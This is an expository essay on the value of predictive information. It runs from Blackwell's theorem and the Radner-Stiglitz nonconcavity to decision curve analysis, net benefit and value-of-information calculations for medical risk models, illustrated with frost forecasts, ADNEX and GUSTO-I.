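By Blackwell's theorem, predictor A is at least as good as predictor B for every user exactly when someone who sees only A's output could produce B's by adding noise. Economists call B a garbling of A in that case. "Every user" means every set of actions, payoffs and starting beliefs.

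In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell took the idea of "more informative" from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that a predictor is at least as good as any garbling of it, and the converse for problems with two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of the general equivalence and extended it to predictors with infinitely many possible outputs.

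QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that fits the frost problem. Suppose a forecast has three levels. Before a frost it is "high" 60% of the time, "medium" 30% and "low" 10%. Before a clear night the shares for high and low are swapped. A newspaper prints "frost" when the forecast is high and "clear" when it is low, and tosses a coin to choose between them when it is medium. The newspaper's yes/no forecast is right 75% of the time on both kinds of night.

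Frost occurs on 20% of nights. The chance of frost is 60% after a forecast of "high", 20% after "medium" and 4% after "low". It is 43% after the newspaper forecasts "frost" and 7.7% after it forecasts "clear". The table shows the forecasts' value per night to users who all lose 10 in an unprotected frost but pay different amounts for protection.

| Cost of protection | Value of the three-level forecast | Value of the newspaper's forecast |
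|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

No user does better with the newspaper than with the original forecast, because a reader of the original can toss the coin themselves and then act as the newspaper's reader would. The user who pays 2 loses nothing from the coin toss, because protecting and not protecting cost that user the same when the chance of frost is 20%.

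The other half of the theorem is harder to prove and more surprising. If no amount of added noise can turn A into B, then some user strictly prefers B, even if A looks far better by ordinary standards.

For yes/no forecasts of a yes/no event, Blackwell's condition is easy to check. Forecast A is better than forecast B for everyone if the event is at least as likely after A's warnings as after B's, and no more likely when A gives no warning than when B gives none. Two of the earlier frost forecasts are each correct on 90% of nights, but neither meets this condition against the other. The first catches every frost, and frost follows 67% of its warnings and none of its "clear" forecasts. The second never gives a false alarm, so frost follows all of its warnings, but it also follows 11% of its "clear" forecasts. The grower who pays 1 for protection should prefer the first, but a user who pays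 6 gains 0.20 a night from the first and 0.40 from the second.

For models that give a probability or a score, model A is better than model B for every user only if its hit rate is at least as high at every false alarm rate. If their ROC curves cross, some users should prefer A and others B, regardless of which has the larger area under its curve. Which model is better often depends on the user in practice, as it did with ECMWF's physics-based and AI forecasts in southern European cities.

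Blackwell found some problems where the order does identify a best option. Suppose 10% of a population have one trait and 30% have another, and an investigator wants to know whether the traits are unrelated or overlap by some other known amount. The investigator can sample from one of four groups, the people with or without the first trait and the people with or without the second. Sampling from the rarest group, the 10%, is best whatever the investigator will do with the answer, and sampling from the 90% who lack that trait is worst. The order can't rank the other two groups, the 30% and the 70%, against each other.

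With three or more states, even very small changes in the tests' probabilities can break a ranking that holds for all users. Suppose test A is positive with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which of three equally likely states is true. Test B is positive with probability 0.49, 0.50 or 0.52 in the same three states, so it is always close to a coin toss. Yet by Blackwell's criterion, A is not better for everyone. Either result of A leaves the chance of the middle state at one third, while B moves it slightly, to 33.1% after a positive result or 33.6% after a negative one. Someone who needs to know only whether the middle state is true can therefore learn a little from B but nothing from A.

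The theorem also explains why a single score can't rank predictors for all users. QuantEcon describes an equivalent condition from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who counted any concave function of beliefs as a measure of uncertainty. A is better than B for everyone exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much by every such measure. The Brier score and log-loss each correspond to only one of infinitely many measures. A better Brier score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reliable forecast to be better for everyone.

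### Why a little information can be worth nothing

To draw a value curve, an analyst needs a family of predictors that runs from useless to perfect. Frost forecasts that are right with probability $q$ on both frosty and frost-free nights form such a family. Bagh and Kusunose (2019), in *On the Economic Value of Signals*, prove that when there are two states, making a signal more accurate in both never lowers its value to any user, provided that the signal was already right at least half the time in each. The curve therefore never falls, but this result does not determine how fast or where it rises.

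Radner and Stiglitz's *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) gives conditions under which the marginal value of information is zero at the start of the curve. Let $\theta$ measure the amount of information, with $\theta=0$ meaning none, and let $\pi_\theta(y\mid\omega)$ be the probability of prediction $y$ in state $\omega$. The first condition is that there are finitely many states and predictions, and the second is that each $\pi_\theta(y\mid\omega)$ changes smoothly as $\theta$ rises from zero. The third is that the user has a best rule for choosing actions that changes continuously with $\theta$, starting from a rule that gives the same action after every prediction.

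Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, give a short explanation. A small increase in $\theta$ has two effects. The user starts to adjust the action, but the starting action $a_0$ was already the best one, so a slight adjustment gains almost nothing. The increase also makes some predictions more likely and others less likely, but the user is still taking nearly the same action after all of them, so it hardly matters which one arrives. In symbols,

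$$V'(0)=\sum_\omega p_0(\omega)\,u(a_0,\omega)\sum_y\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(y\mid\omega)}{\partial\theta}\bigg|_{\theta=0}=0,$$

because the probabilities of all the predictions always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. If information is worth something eventually but its marginal value starts at zero, the marginal value must rise somewhere along the way. Information then has increasing returns over part of its range, unlike most goods.

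The grower's curve is an extreme example of this. It stays at zero until $q$ reaches 0.69 because, below that, the chance of frost even after a "clear" forecast is above 10%, the threshold at which protecting pays.

The flat stretch, where a prediction has no value, is longer when the base rate is further from the user's cost-loss ratio, measured in odds. The odds of frost are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the odds at the grower's threshold are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, so the forecast has to shift the odds by a factor of 0.25/0.111 = 2.25 to change the grower's decision. A forecast that is right with probability $q$ shifts them by $q/(1-q)$, which reaches 2.25 at $q$ = 0.69. For the grower with the hardier crop, who should protect only above 83.3%, the factor is 20, and $q$ has to reach 95.2%.

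Increasing returns change how people should buy information. Suppose the grower can choose any accuracy and pays 0.15 a night for each 0.1 above a coin toss. The forecast with $q$ = 0.8 would cost 0.45 but is worth only 0.28. A perfect forecast would cost 0.75 and is worth 0.80, so the grower should buy it. If the price rises to 0.17, the perfect forecast costs 0.85 and the grower should buy nothing. A mediocre forecast is not the best choice at any price. Radner and Stiglitz concluded more generally that demand for information jumps as its price changes, that nobody buys small amounts, and that people tend to specialise in producing it.

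### When the first improvement pays

Stiglitz later described the assumptions behind the 1984 result as natural, but Chade and Schlee called them fairly strong in an earlier version of their paper, *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*. They tested the assumptions one at a time and constructed examples in which dropping one makes the first bit of information valuable.

One requirement is that the user starts with a single best action. In one of Chade and Schlee's counterexamples, a user chooses how much to stake on an event that is equally likely to bring a gain or an equal loss. All stakes are equally good beforehand, so the slightest hint is enough to decide between staking everything and staking nothing, and value rises in a straight line from zero. The same happens in the frost problem if protection costs 2 instead of 1. The user's threshold then equals the 20% base rate, and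 a forecast is worth $3.2(q-0.5)$ a night. With $q$ = 0.6, it is worth 0.32 to this user, while the same forecast in the same weather is worth nothing to the original grower. When people are ranked for limited help, the problem often starts with such a tie because everyone looks alike without a prediction, so value can rise steeply with the first improvement in prediction.

The other requirement is that a small amount of information moves beliefs only slightly. A detector that rarely signals but is never wrong when it does violates this requirement. Suppose a forecaster can identify a share $g$ of clear nights with certainty and is silent on all other nights. The original grower can skip protection on the identified nights and saves 1 each time, so the forecaster is worth $0.8g$ a night. This value rises with $g$ from zero, with no flat stretch, even though the same grower gets nothing from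 an ordinary forecast that is right 60% of the time.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007), by Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte, gives a condition that depends only on the information. It takes the average distance that predictions move beliefs and divides it by the amount of information $\theta$. If this ratio goes to zero as $\theta$ does, the marginal value of information at $\theta = 0$ is zero for every user, whatever their preferences. If it doesn't, then under general assumptions the marginal value there is positive for at least one user.

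The ordinary frost forecasts don't meet the condition. With frost on 20% of nights, they move the grower's belief by an average of $0.64(q-0.5)$, so the ratio of that movement to $q-0.5$ stays at 0.64 however close $q$ is to 0.5. These forecasts therefore don't necessarily produce a flat start. The original grower's curve starts flat because the 20% chance of frost is above the 10% threshold for protection. The user who pays 2 for protection has no such gap, so that user's curve doesn't start flat.

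De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, combine the two sides, distinguishing users by how their best action responds to beliefs. In their example, someone deciding how much insurance to buy learns that the chance of a loss is higher or lower than they thought by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the person is clearly better off without insurance, the news is worth nothing. If they are exactly undecided about whether to insure, its value is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If they already have insurance and can adjust the cover, its value is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, because the old cover was already nearly right.

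The kind of information also matters. De Lara and Gossner compare briefly watching a noisy measurement with waiting for a rare event that is more common in one state than the other. The table gives the marginal value of the first moment of observation.

| User's position beforehand | Noisy continuous measurement | Rare events |
|---|---|---|
| One action clearly best | Zero | Positive if a single event would change the action, otherwise zero |
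| Undecided between two actions | Infinite | Positive and finite |
| Best action changes smoothly with beliefs | Positive and finite | Positive and finite |

The flat start is common but not universal. It is most likely where the default action is clearly best and the predictor improves by becoming slightly more reliable everywhere. Chade and Schlee doubt that anyone will find a general theorem guaranteeing diminishing returns throughout. They show that if better predictors can produce more extreme probabilities than worse ones, as they usually can, there is some decision for which value doesn't have diminishing returns. For example, a forecast that never gives a chance of frost below 12% is worthless to the original grower, and becomes useful only once improvements bring some of its probabilities below 10%.

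### Fitting the predictor to the decision

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gets diminishing returns by defining the problem differently. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, using any of a broad class of distance measures, such as the expected reduction in Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Many predictors contain the same amount of information by this measure, and Whitmeyer assumes that the user gets the one that best suits the decision.

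Under these assumptions the value curve is always concave, meaning it never has increasing returns. In the simplest case, where the amount is just the expected distance, the proof uses a coin toss. Tossing a coin to choose between the best predictor with 1 unit of information and the best with 3 units provides 2 units on average and has a value halfway between theirs. The best predictor with 2 units must be worth at least that much, so the curve can't fall below a straight line between any two of its points. Since the curve ends above zero, the first bit of information must have positive value.

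In the original grower's case, two predictors that provide the same amount of information differ in value. The ordinary forecast that is right 60% of the time reduces uncertainty about frost by 0.0186 bits, but it is worth nothing because its information is spread thinly over all nights and never changes a decision. A forecaster who identifies 7% of clear nights with certainty and is otherwise silent also provides 0.0186 bits, but saves the grower 0.056 a night because the information is concentrated on a few nights when it changes the decision.

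Whitmeyer also considers the opposite assumption, that the user gets the least useful predictor with a given amount of information. With finitely many states and actions, the curve then starts flat for almost all starting beliefs. Real predictors are somewhere between the two extremes. A modeller working for one grower can train a model to find nights that are almost certainly clear. A weather service with thousands of users can't tailor its errors to all of them, and a model trained to minimise an average error isn't tailored to any particular decision. The concave curve is therefore best read as showing what a developer could achieve by designing a predictor for a single known decision.

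### How much depends on the scale

Radner and Stiglitz warned that the marginal value of information depends on how one measures its quantity. Chade and Schlee give an example with two formulas for a noisy measurement of an unknown $s$. In the first, the signal is $s\sqrt{\theta}$ plus noise, which is equivalent to taking $\theta$ independent measurements. In the second, it is $s\theta$ plus noise. For a user whose best action changes smoothly with beliefs, the marginal value at $\theta = 0$ is positive in the first case and zero in the second. Yet both formulas describe the same set of signals, since the signal at $\theta = 4$ in the first is the signal at $\theta = 2$ in the second.

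Howard's bidding problem shows how much relabelling can change the curve's shape. The firm didn't know its own cost, and perfect knowledge of it was worth 1/96. If the firm expects a cost of $m$, its best bid is $(2+m)/2$ and its expected profit is $(2-m)^2/8$. Averaging this profit over the predictions of an imperfect cost model shows that the model is worth exactly $R^2/96$, where $R^2$ is its explained variance. Its value relative to perfect knowledge is therefore $R^2$. The table shows this curve on three scales.

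| Explained variance ($R^2$) | Correlation between prediction and cost | Reduction in typical error | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 13% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Whether early or late improvements in a model appear to matter more depends on how its quality is measured. Value rises in a straight line with explained variance. It starts flat against correlation and has increasing returns throughout. It has diminishing returns against the reduction in typical error (the root mean square error), and the first half of that reduction brings three quarters of the value.

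Changing the accuracy scale can remove a zero slope at a single point. It can't remove the grower's flat stretch, though, because a worthless forecast is worthless on any scale. It can change how long the flat stretch looks and the shape of the curve after it. Plotted against accuracy, the value of a yes/no forecast can never have diminishing returns. As Bagh and Kusunose's proofs show, the expected payoff changes in a straight line with accuracy under any fixed rule for acting on the forecast, and the best use of the forecast follows whichever line is highest. Diminishing returns appear only if accuracy itself gets harder to produce.

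Suppose the original grower can combine several forecasts, each right on 60% of nights, with independent errors. The best rule is to skip protection when the "clear" forecasts outnumber the "frost" forecasts by at least three.

| Number of forecasts | Value per night | Average gain per forecast added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.028 |
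| 10 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

One or two of these forecasts have no value, but three together do, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would reject them all. After the third, each additional forecast mostly adds less than the one before, as the total approaches 0.80, the value of perfect prediction. The economists Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved that with finitely many states and actions, the marginal value of further independent observations eventually falls. It may not fall if the range of actions and payoffs is unlimited, and Chade and Schlee construct a decision in which the value of a larger sample grows at an increasing rate.

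Changing the scale on which information is measured does not change how much to buy, because the costs are rescaled too. Chade and Schlee prove that if the value of information minus its cost dips before it rises, no rescaling can remove the dip. The most useful horizontal axis for deciding whether to improve a predictor is therefore whatever the developer has to pay for, such as sensors, labelled cases or months of work. A curve drawn against accuracy or $R^2$ can inform that decision only if the developer also estimates what each step along the axis costs.

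## Medical risk models and net benefit, from 2006

A doctor who knows a patient's predicted risk faces much the same choice as the frost grower, who can act now and accept a smaller loss or wait and risk a larger one. Yet medical researchers have traditionally judged risk models by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the area unchanged, but a doctor who relied on the resulting numbers would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. They conclude that no area is high enough to label a model useful.

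The area under the ROC curve can also be insufficient for choosing between two models. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* gives the example of two prostate cancer models with areas of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the larger area was somewhat miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities didn't match how often cancer occurred. Those facts don't determine which model, if either, would lead to better decisions about biopsies.

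A full decision analysis could settle the question, but it often requires extra data on costs and preferences. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a simpler method that needs only the data used to test the model and a range of thresholds for acting. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues write in *Hypothesis* that net benefit, which this method calculates, is now the most widely used measure of clinical utility for medical prediction models.

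### Calculating net benefit

Suppose a doctor would order a biopsy only if the risk of high-grade cancer were at least 10%. At exactly 10% the doctor has no preference, so one chance in ten of finding a cancer must balance nine chances in ten of an unnecessary biopsy. Finding a cancer is therefore worth nine times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. In general, if the threshold probability is $t$, one false positive cancels $t/(1-t)$ of a true positive. Among $n$ patients,

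$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.06 is as good as treating six sick patients in every hundred and nobody else. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, treating everyone has a net benefit of $s-(1-s)\,t/(1-t)$, where $s$ is the base rate, and a perfect predictor has a net benefit of $s$.

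The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

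In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and a model flags 80 of them along with 180 of the healthy patients. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. Treating everyone gives 100 true positives and 900 false positives, for a net benefit of (100 − 900/9)/1,000 = 0. Treating only the flagged patients gives a net benefit of (80 − 180/9)/1,000 = 0.06, and a perfect predictor would give 0.10. The table shows the same flags at other thresholds.

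| Threshold | Treat everyone | Treat flagged patients | Perfect prediction | Value of the flags | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 30% | −0.286 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

A decision curve plots the net benefit of each strategy against the threshold. The value of the prediction is the height of the model's curve above the better of the two defaults, treating everyone or treating no one. At a 2% threshold, the model's flags have their highest net benefit in the table, but they add no value because treating everyone has a higher net benefit.

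A model that gives probabilities can flag different patients at each threshold, so it can be useful over a wider range of thresholds. In a hypothetical prostate cancer study, Vickers and his co-authors find that a model with an area of 0.79 beats both defaults except at thresholds below 2 or 3%. A patient who is that worried about cancer should go straight to biopsy. They stop the curve at 20% because they think no doctor or patient could reasonably demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

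Where doctors currently treat everyone, counting the unnecessary treatments that a model avoids can be more natural. The number avoided per patient is the gain in net benefit over treating everyone, divided by $t/(1-t)$. The example model gains 0.06 at a threshold of 10%, which is equivalent to avoiding 54 unnecessary biopsies per 100 patients without missing a cancer. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes this "net benefit for the untreated" from the usual version for the treated.

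### The cost-loss model in other units

A user who pays $C$ for protection and would lose $L$ without it saves $L-C$ on each true positive, compared with never protecting, and wastes $C$ on each false positive. Dividing the average saving by $L-C$ gives

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{C}{L-C},$$

which is the net benefit at a threshold equal to the cost-loss ratio $C/L$. Peirce's profit formula of 1884 has the same form. The relative value of 0.60 at a threshold of 10% is the model's hit rate of 80% minus its false alarm rate of 20%, the peak that the cost-loss model predicts where the threshold equals the base rate. The flags have value only for thresholds between 2.7% and 30.8%, the chances of disease for patients without and with a flag.

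ADNEX looks less impressive by the same calculation than by its area under the curve of 0.91. Van Calster and his co-authors tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of those women and 164 with benign tumours. Its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery for everyone and 0.485 for perfect prediction. The model therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over operating on everyone, equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women. Most of its net benefit came from the high base rate, because nearly half the women had cancer and operating on everyone would already have had a high net benefit.

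These figures assume that doctors take the probabilities at face value, but ADNEX underestimated risk in this group, which had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues also report expected cost, a related measure that fixes how bad each kind of error is and then finds the best cut-off. With a missed cancer counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best cut-off was 6% rather than 10%, and using it would raise the model's relative value from 0.25 to about 0.32. Expected cost therefore measures the value of a prediction when it is used in the best way. Net benefit measures its value when it is used as issued, so a badly miscalibrated model can have a lower net benefit than a default.

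### When staff cannot treat everyone flagged

Net benefit assumes that every patient above the risk threshold gets treatment. Singh, Shah and Vickers use the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit that remains when resources are limited (*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, 2023).

Suppose a clinic can treat only 50 of the 1,000 patients. It treats the 50 with the highest predicted risk, of whom 40 are sick and 10 are healthy. Its net benefit is then 0.040 − 0.010/9 = 0.039, not 0.060. Now suppose developers improve the model so that it flags 95 of the sick instead of 80, with no more false positives. Without the treatment limit, net benefit would rise from 0.060 to 0.075. But if the top 50 still include only 40 sick patients, the clinic gains nothing, because it can't treat the additional patients the model flags. Even a perfect model would give this clinic a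 net benefit of only 0.050. A better model would help the clinic only if it put more sick patients in the top 50.

Singh and his co-authors use the example of an intensive care unit with only three free beds. They also consider a softer limit, in which the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the net benefit lost to the bed limit, but each false positive then carries a higher penalty.

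Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, estimated the losses for a planned programme at Stanford Hospital. A model would predict which newly admitted patients were likely to die within a year, and doctors would offer those patients advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want. A palliative care nurse reviewed charts and judged planning appropriate for 29% of patients. Measured against the nurse's judgement, the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86.

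The researchers took the costs and savings mainly from a trial of palliative care consultations and simulated 5,000 days of admissions. If staff could follow up every correct flag, their figures imply a saving of about $1,400 per admission compared with offering planning to nobody. Perfect identification would save about $2,500. They then limited what staff could do:

| Conditions | Share of the model's best-case saving |
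|---|---|
| One planning conversation a day | just under 50% |
| Five a day | nearly 100% |
| No daily limit, but planning takes four days on average and some patients leave first | 62.5% |
| Three a day, planning takes two days on average, and 10% of patients are unsuitable for non-clinical reasons | about 66% |
| The same, with an outpatient service that reaches half of those missed | 76% |

Extra capacity soon stopped helping because few days had four or more suitable patients. Adding an outpatient service that reached half the missed patients saved more than adding one inpatient conversation a day, whatever the starting capacity. The simulation probably understates the effect of limited staff because Jung and colleagues capped only true positives, so false positives took up none of the day's places.

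Some researchers start from staff capacity when they choose the cut-off. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, bases the cut-off on the share of patients for whom the hospital wants an alert, rather than on a clinical preference. *Decision Curve Analysis for Evaluating Machine Learning Models* combines decision curves with workload to choose a cut-off for predicting which patients will leave intensive care the next day. These predictions are meant to help recruit patients to clinical trials.

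### True risk and true outcome

"Perfect prediction" by a risk model can mean correctly predicting each patient's outcome or correctly estimating each patient's true risk. Perfect outcome predictions give a net benefit equal to the base rate. Perfect risk estimates usually give less, because some patients with a 30% risk will fall ill and others won't, but the model gives them all the same estimate.

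In the example, 20 of the 740 patients without a flag are sick. Suppose that 40 of the 740 have a true risk of 25%, which the model underestimates, and that every other patient is on the correct side of the 10% threshold. Doctors who knew the true risks would also treat those 40, adding 10 true positives and 30 false positives. Net benefit would rise from 0.060 to 0.067. Correcting the risks cannot close the remaining gap to 0.100, which comes from not knowing outcomes.

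True risk also depends on what doctors measure. The average risk among patients of the same age and blood pressure may hide large differences that a blood test would reveal. A new test can therefore raise the maximum achievable net benefit, while more data on the same measurements can at best give a model the correct risks for those measurements.

Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, calculate how much a model loses because its developers had a limited number of patients. Their expected value of perfect information (EVPI) compares the model with the correct one for the same predictors. Nobody knows the correct model, so they use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one to see how much the results might have varied:

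1. Develop the model on the original sample and record each patient's predicted risk $\pi_i$.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the original patients, allowing repeats. Develop a new model on it, going through every step again, including the choice of predictors.
3. Treat the new model as if it were correct, and use it to assign a "true" risk $p_i$ to each of the original patients.
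4. Calculate three net benefits, using $p_i$ in place of the actual outcomes: for treating everyone, for treating those with $\pi_i>t$, and for treating those with $p_i>t$. A treated patient contributes $p_i-(1-p_i)\,t/(1-t)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about a thousand times and average each of the three.

Then

$$\text{EVPI}=\overline{\text{NB}}_{\text{correct}}-\max\{0,\ \overline{\text{NB}}_{\text{model}},\ \overline{\text{NB}}_{\text{all}}\}.$$

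The maximum comes after the averaging because doctors who don't know the correct model must choose one strategy for all the models that might be correct.

The researchers tested the method on GUSTO-I, a trial with 40,830 heart attack patients. They drew a random sample of 1,000 patients, 6.7% of whom died within 30 days, and developed a model of the risk of death within 30 days from predictors such as age and blood pressure. The table shows the results at a 2% risk threshold for more aggressive treatment. The base rate determines the last row.

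| Strategy | Net benefit | Gain over treating everyone | Equivalent unnecessary treatments avoided per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.0478 | 0 | 0 |
| Model from 1,000 patients | 0.0484 | 0.0006 | 3 |
| Correct model, same predictors | 0.0489 | 0.0011 | 5 |
| Known outcomes | 0.067 | 0.019 | 93 |

The EVPI is 0.0005. The correct model would gain 87% more over treating everyone than the proposed one does, so the proposed model obtains a little over half of the gain its predictors allow. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is substantial when the correct model's gain is about twice the proposed model's, and this case is close to that. But the proposed model obtains about 3% of the gain possible from knowing every outcome in advance, and the correct model about 6%. A larger sample can't bring the proposed model much closer to that gain. When the threshold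 is so far below the base rate, treating everyone is hard to beat without much better information about who will survive.

The EVPI depended heavily on sample size. With 250 patients, the proposed model typically offered no expected gain over the defaults at this threshold, although the correct model would have. With all 40,830 patients, the correct model's gain was only 0.4% larger than the proposed model's.

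The method assumes that the model's form is correct, and its inventors advise caution with machine learning models, where that assumption is riskier. It also does not account for differences between the patients in the sample and those doctors will later treat. But developers can adapt it to estimate the value of an extra measurement. If the bootstrap models include a predictor that the proposed model lacks, the result combines the loss from the limited sample with the loss from leaving out that predictor.

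### What more patients are worth

A real study can approach the EVPI but not reach it. Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, estimate the gain from a study of a given size. In each bootstrap round, they again treat the new model as correct. They draw the extra patients and randomly assign deaths according to that model's risks. They then add these patients to the original sample, develop the model again and measure its net benefit against the assumed true risks. The value of the extra patients is the average improvement in net benefit over the best strategy available now.

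They applied this to 1,000 GUSTO-I patients at a threshold of 1%, scaling the results to the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year. The correct model would bring a gain equivalent to 89 more true positives a year, or 8,761 fewer false positives. Collecting data on another 1,000 patients would bring the equivalent of 39 of those 89 true positives, and collecting data on 16,000 would bring 82, so each 1,000 patients after the first would add fewer than 3 on average.

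Standard sample-size rules are designed to achieve statistical precision. Under these rules, this model needs 2,013 patients in total, about a thousand more than the researchers had. Stopping there would forgo more than half the possible gain, and Safari and colleagues find that value keeps rising steeply up to about 4,000 extra patients. Whether the extra data are worth collecting depends on their cost, which the calculation doesn't include.

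### Current guidance on measures

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and his co-authors assess 32 performance measures on two criteria. The first is whether the measure is "proper", meaning that incorrect probabilities can't be expected to score better than the correct ones. The second is whether it either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning and ignores true negatives, meets neither.

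Accuracy is improper at most thresholds that matter to doctors. In the example, the model is correct for 80% of patients, but treating no one is "correct" for 90%. Finley's tornado forecasts had the same problem. It also appeared in real data when the reviewers recalibrated ADNEX to fix its underestimated risks. Every strictly proper measure improved, but most summary measures of classification, the group that includes accuracy and F1, got markedly worse.

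They recommend that researchers always report the area under the ROC curve, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The area and the calibration plot help developers see what to fix. A low area suggests looking for new predictors, while poor calibration suggests that the model doesn't fit the place where doctors are using it. Only the utility measure helps people decide whether to use the model.

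### Objections to net benefit

Vickers and colleagues answer the common complaint that nobody knows the right threshold by arguing that a doctor who can't decide whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use the model anyway. Doctors don't have to agree on one threshold, since the curve covers a range. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries settled on 5% to 40%, and the model beat both defaults across that range.

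Critics also ask how large a gain has to be. In classical decision theory any gain is enough, but collecting the data for a model takes time and may involve an invasive test. To account for this burden in Vickers and Elkin's method, a doctor states how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one case, and the analyst subtracts one divided by that number from the model's net benefit. The GUSTO-I model's gain of 0.0006 would stay positive only if doctors were willing to use it on at least 1,667 patients for each case found. That may be reasonable for a model that uses routine records but not for one that needs a new scan.

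Researchers still disagree about the role of statistical significance in choosing a model. Vickers and his co-authors compare the decision to choosing between two bus routes that have taken 30 and 35 minutes on average. Someone in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference isn't significant. Sadatsafavi and his co-authors argue that uncertainty should matter before a model is adopted, partly because a hospital can't easily remove a model it has built into its records and guidelines, and partly because patients dislike risk. The bus argument is sound for choices that are easy to reverse, as a passenger's is. For other choices, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is more useful than a significance test because it measures the expected loss from choosing wrongly.

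The objection that most affects the numbers is that decision curves compare a model with treating everyone or no one, while doctors often do neither. Suppose that, without the model, doctors would pick out 200 of the 1,000 patients, 65 of whom are sick. Their net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 0.065 − 0.135/9 = 0.050, so a model with a net benefit of 0.060 adds only 0.010. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* therefore allows for doctors who act without an alert when a patient clearly needs it, which lowers the model's estimated benefit. Researchers can also account for this with Vickers and Elkin's formula if they record what doctors do without the model and plot its net benefit as another curve.

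Timing is harder to add. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* points out that standard measures such as the area under the ROC curve ignore when patients finish surgery, when they go home and when the provider is free to see them. Net benefit also ignores when each patient needed care because it is calculated from counts of patients, so a correct warning counts the same whether the provider is free or has no appointments left.

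## Queues and schedules with knowledge of the future, from 2012

Net benefit treats each patient as a separate case, but when patients are waiting for the same doctor, seeing one first delays the others. A prediction about one patient can therefore change the outcome for everyone behind them in the queue. Computer scientists and operations researchers study this problem using "jobs" that share a "server", which may be a processor, a mechanic or a clinician. They usually measure the outcome as the average delay.

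Suppose two jobs reach a server together, one of length 1 and the other of length 10. The job served second waits 1 if the short job goes first and 10 if the long one does. A server that can't tell them apart has to choose at random, which makes this wait 5.5 on average. Perfect prediction cuts it to 1, so it is worth 4.5. A predictor that orders the jobs correctly 80% of the time gives an average wait of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. It is worth 5.5 − 2.8 = 2.7, a relative value of 2.7 / 4.5 = 0.6.

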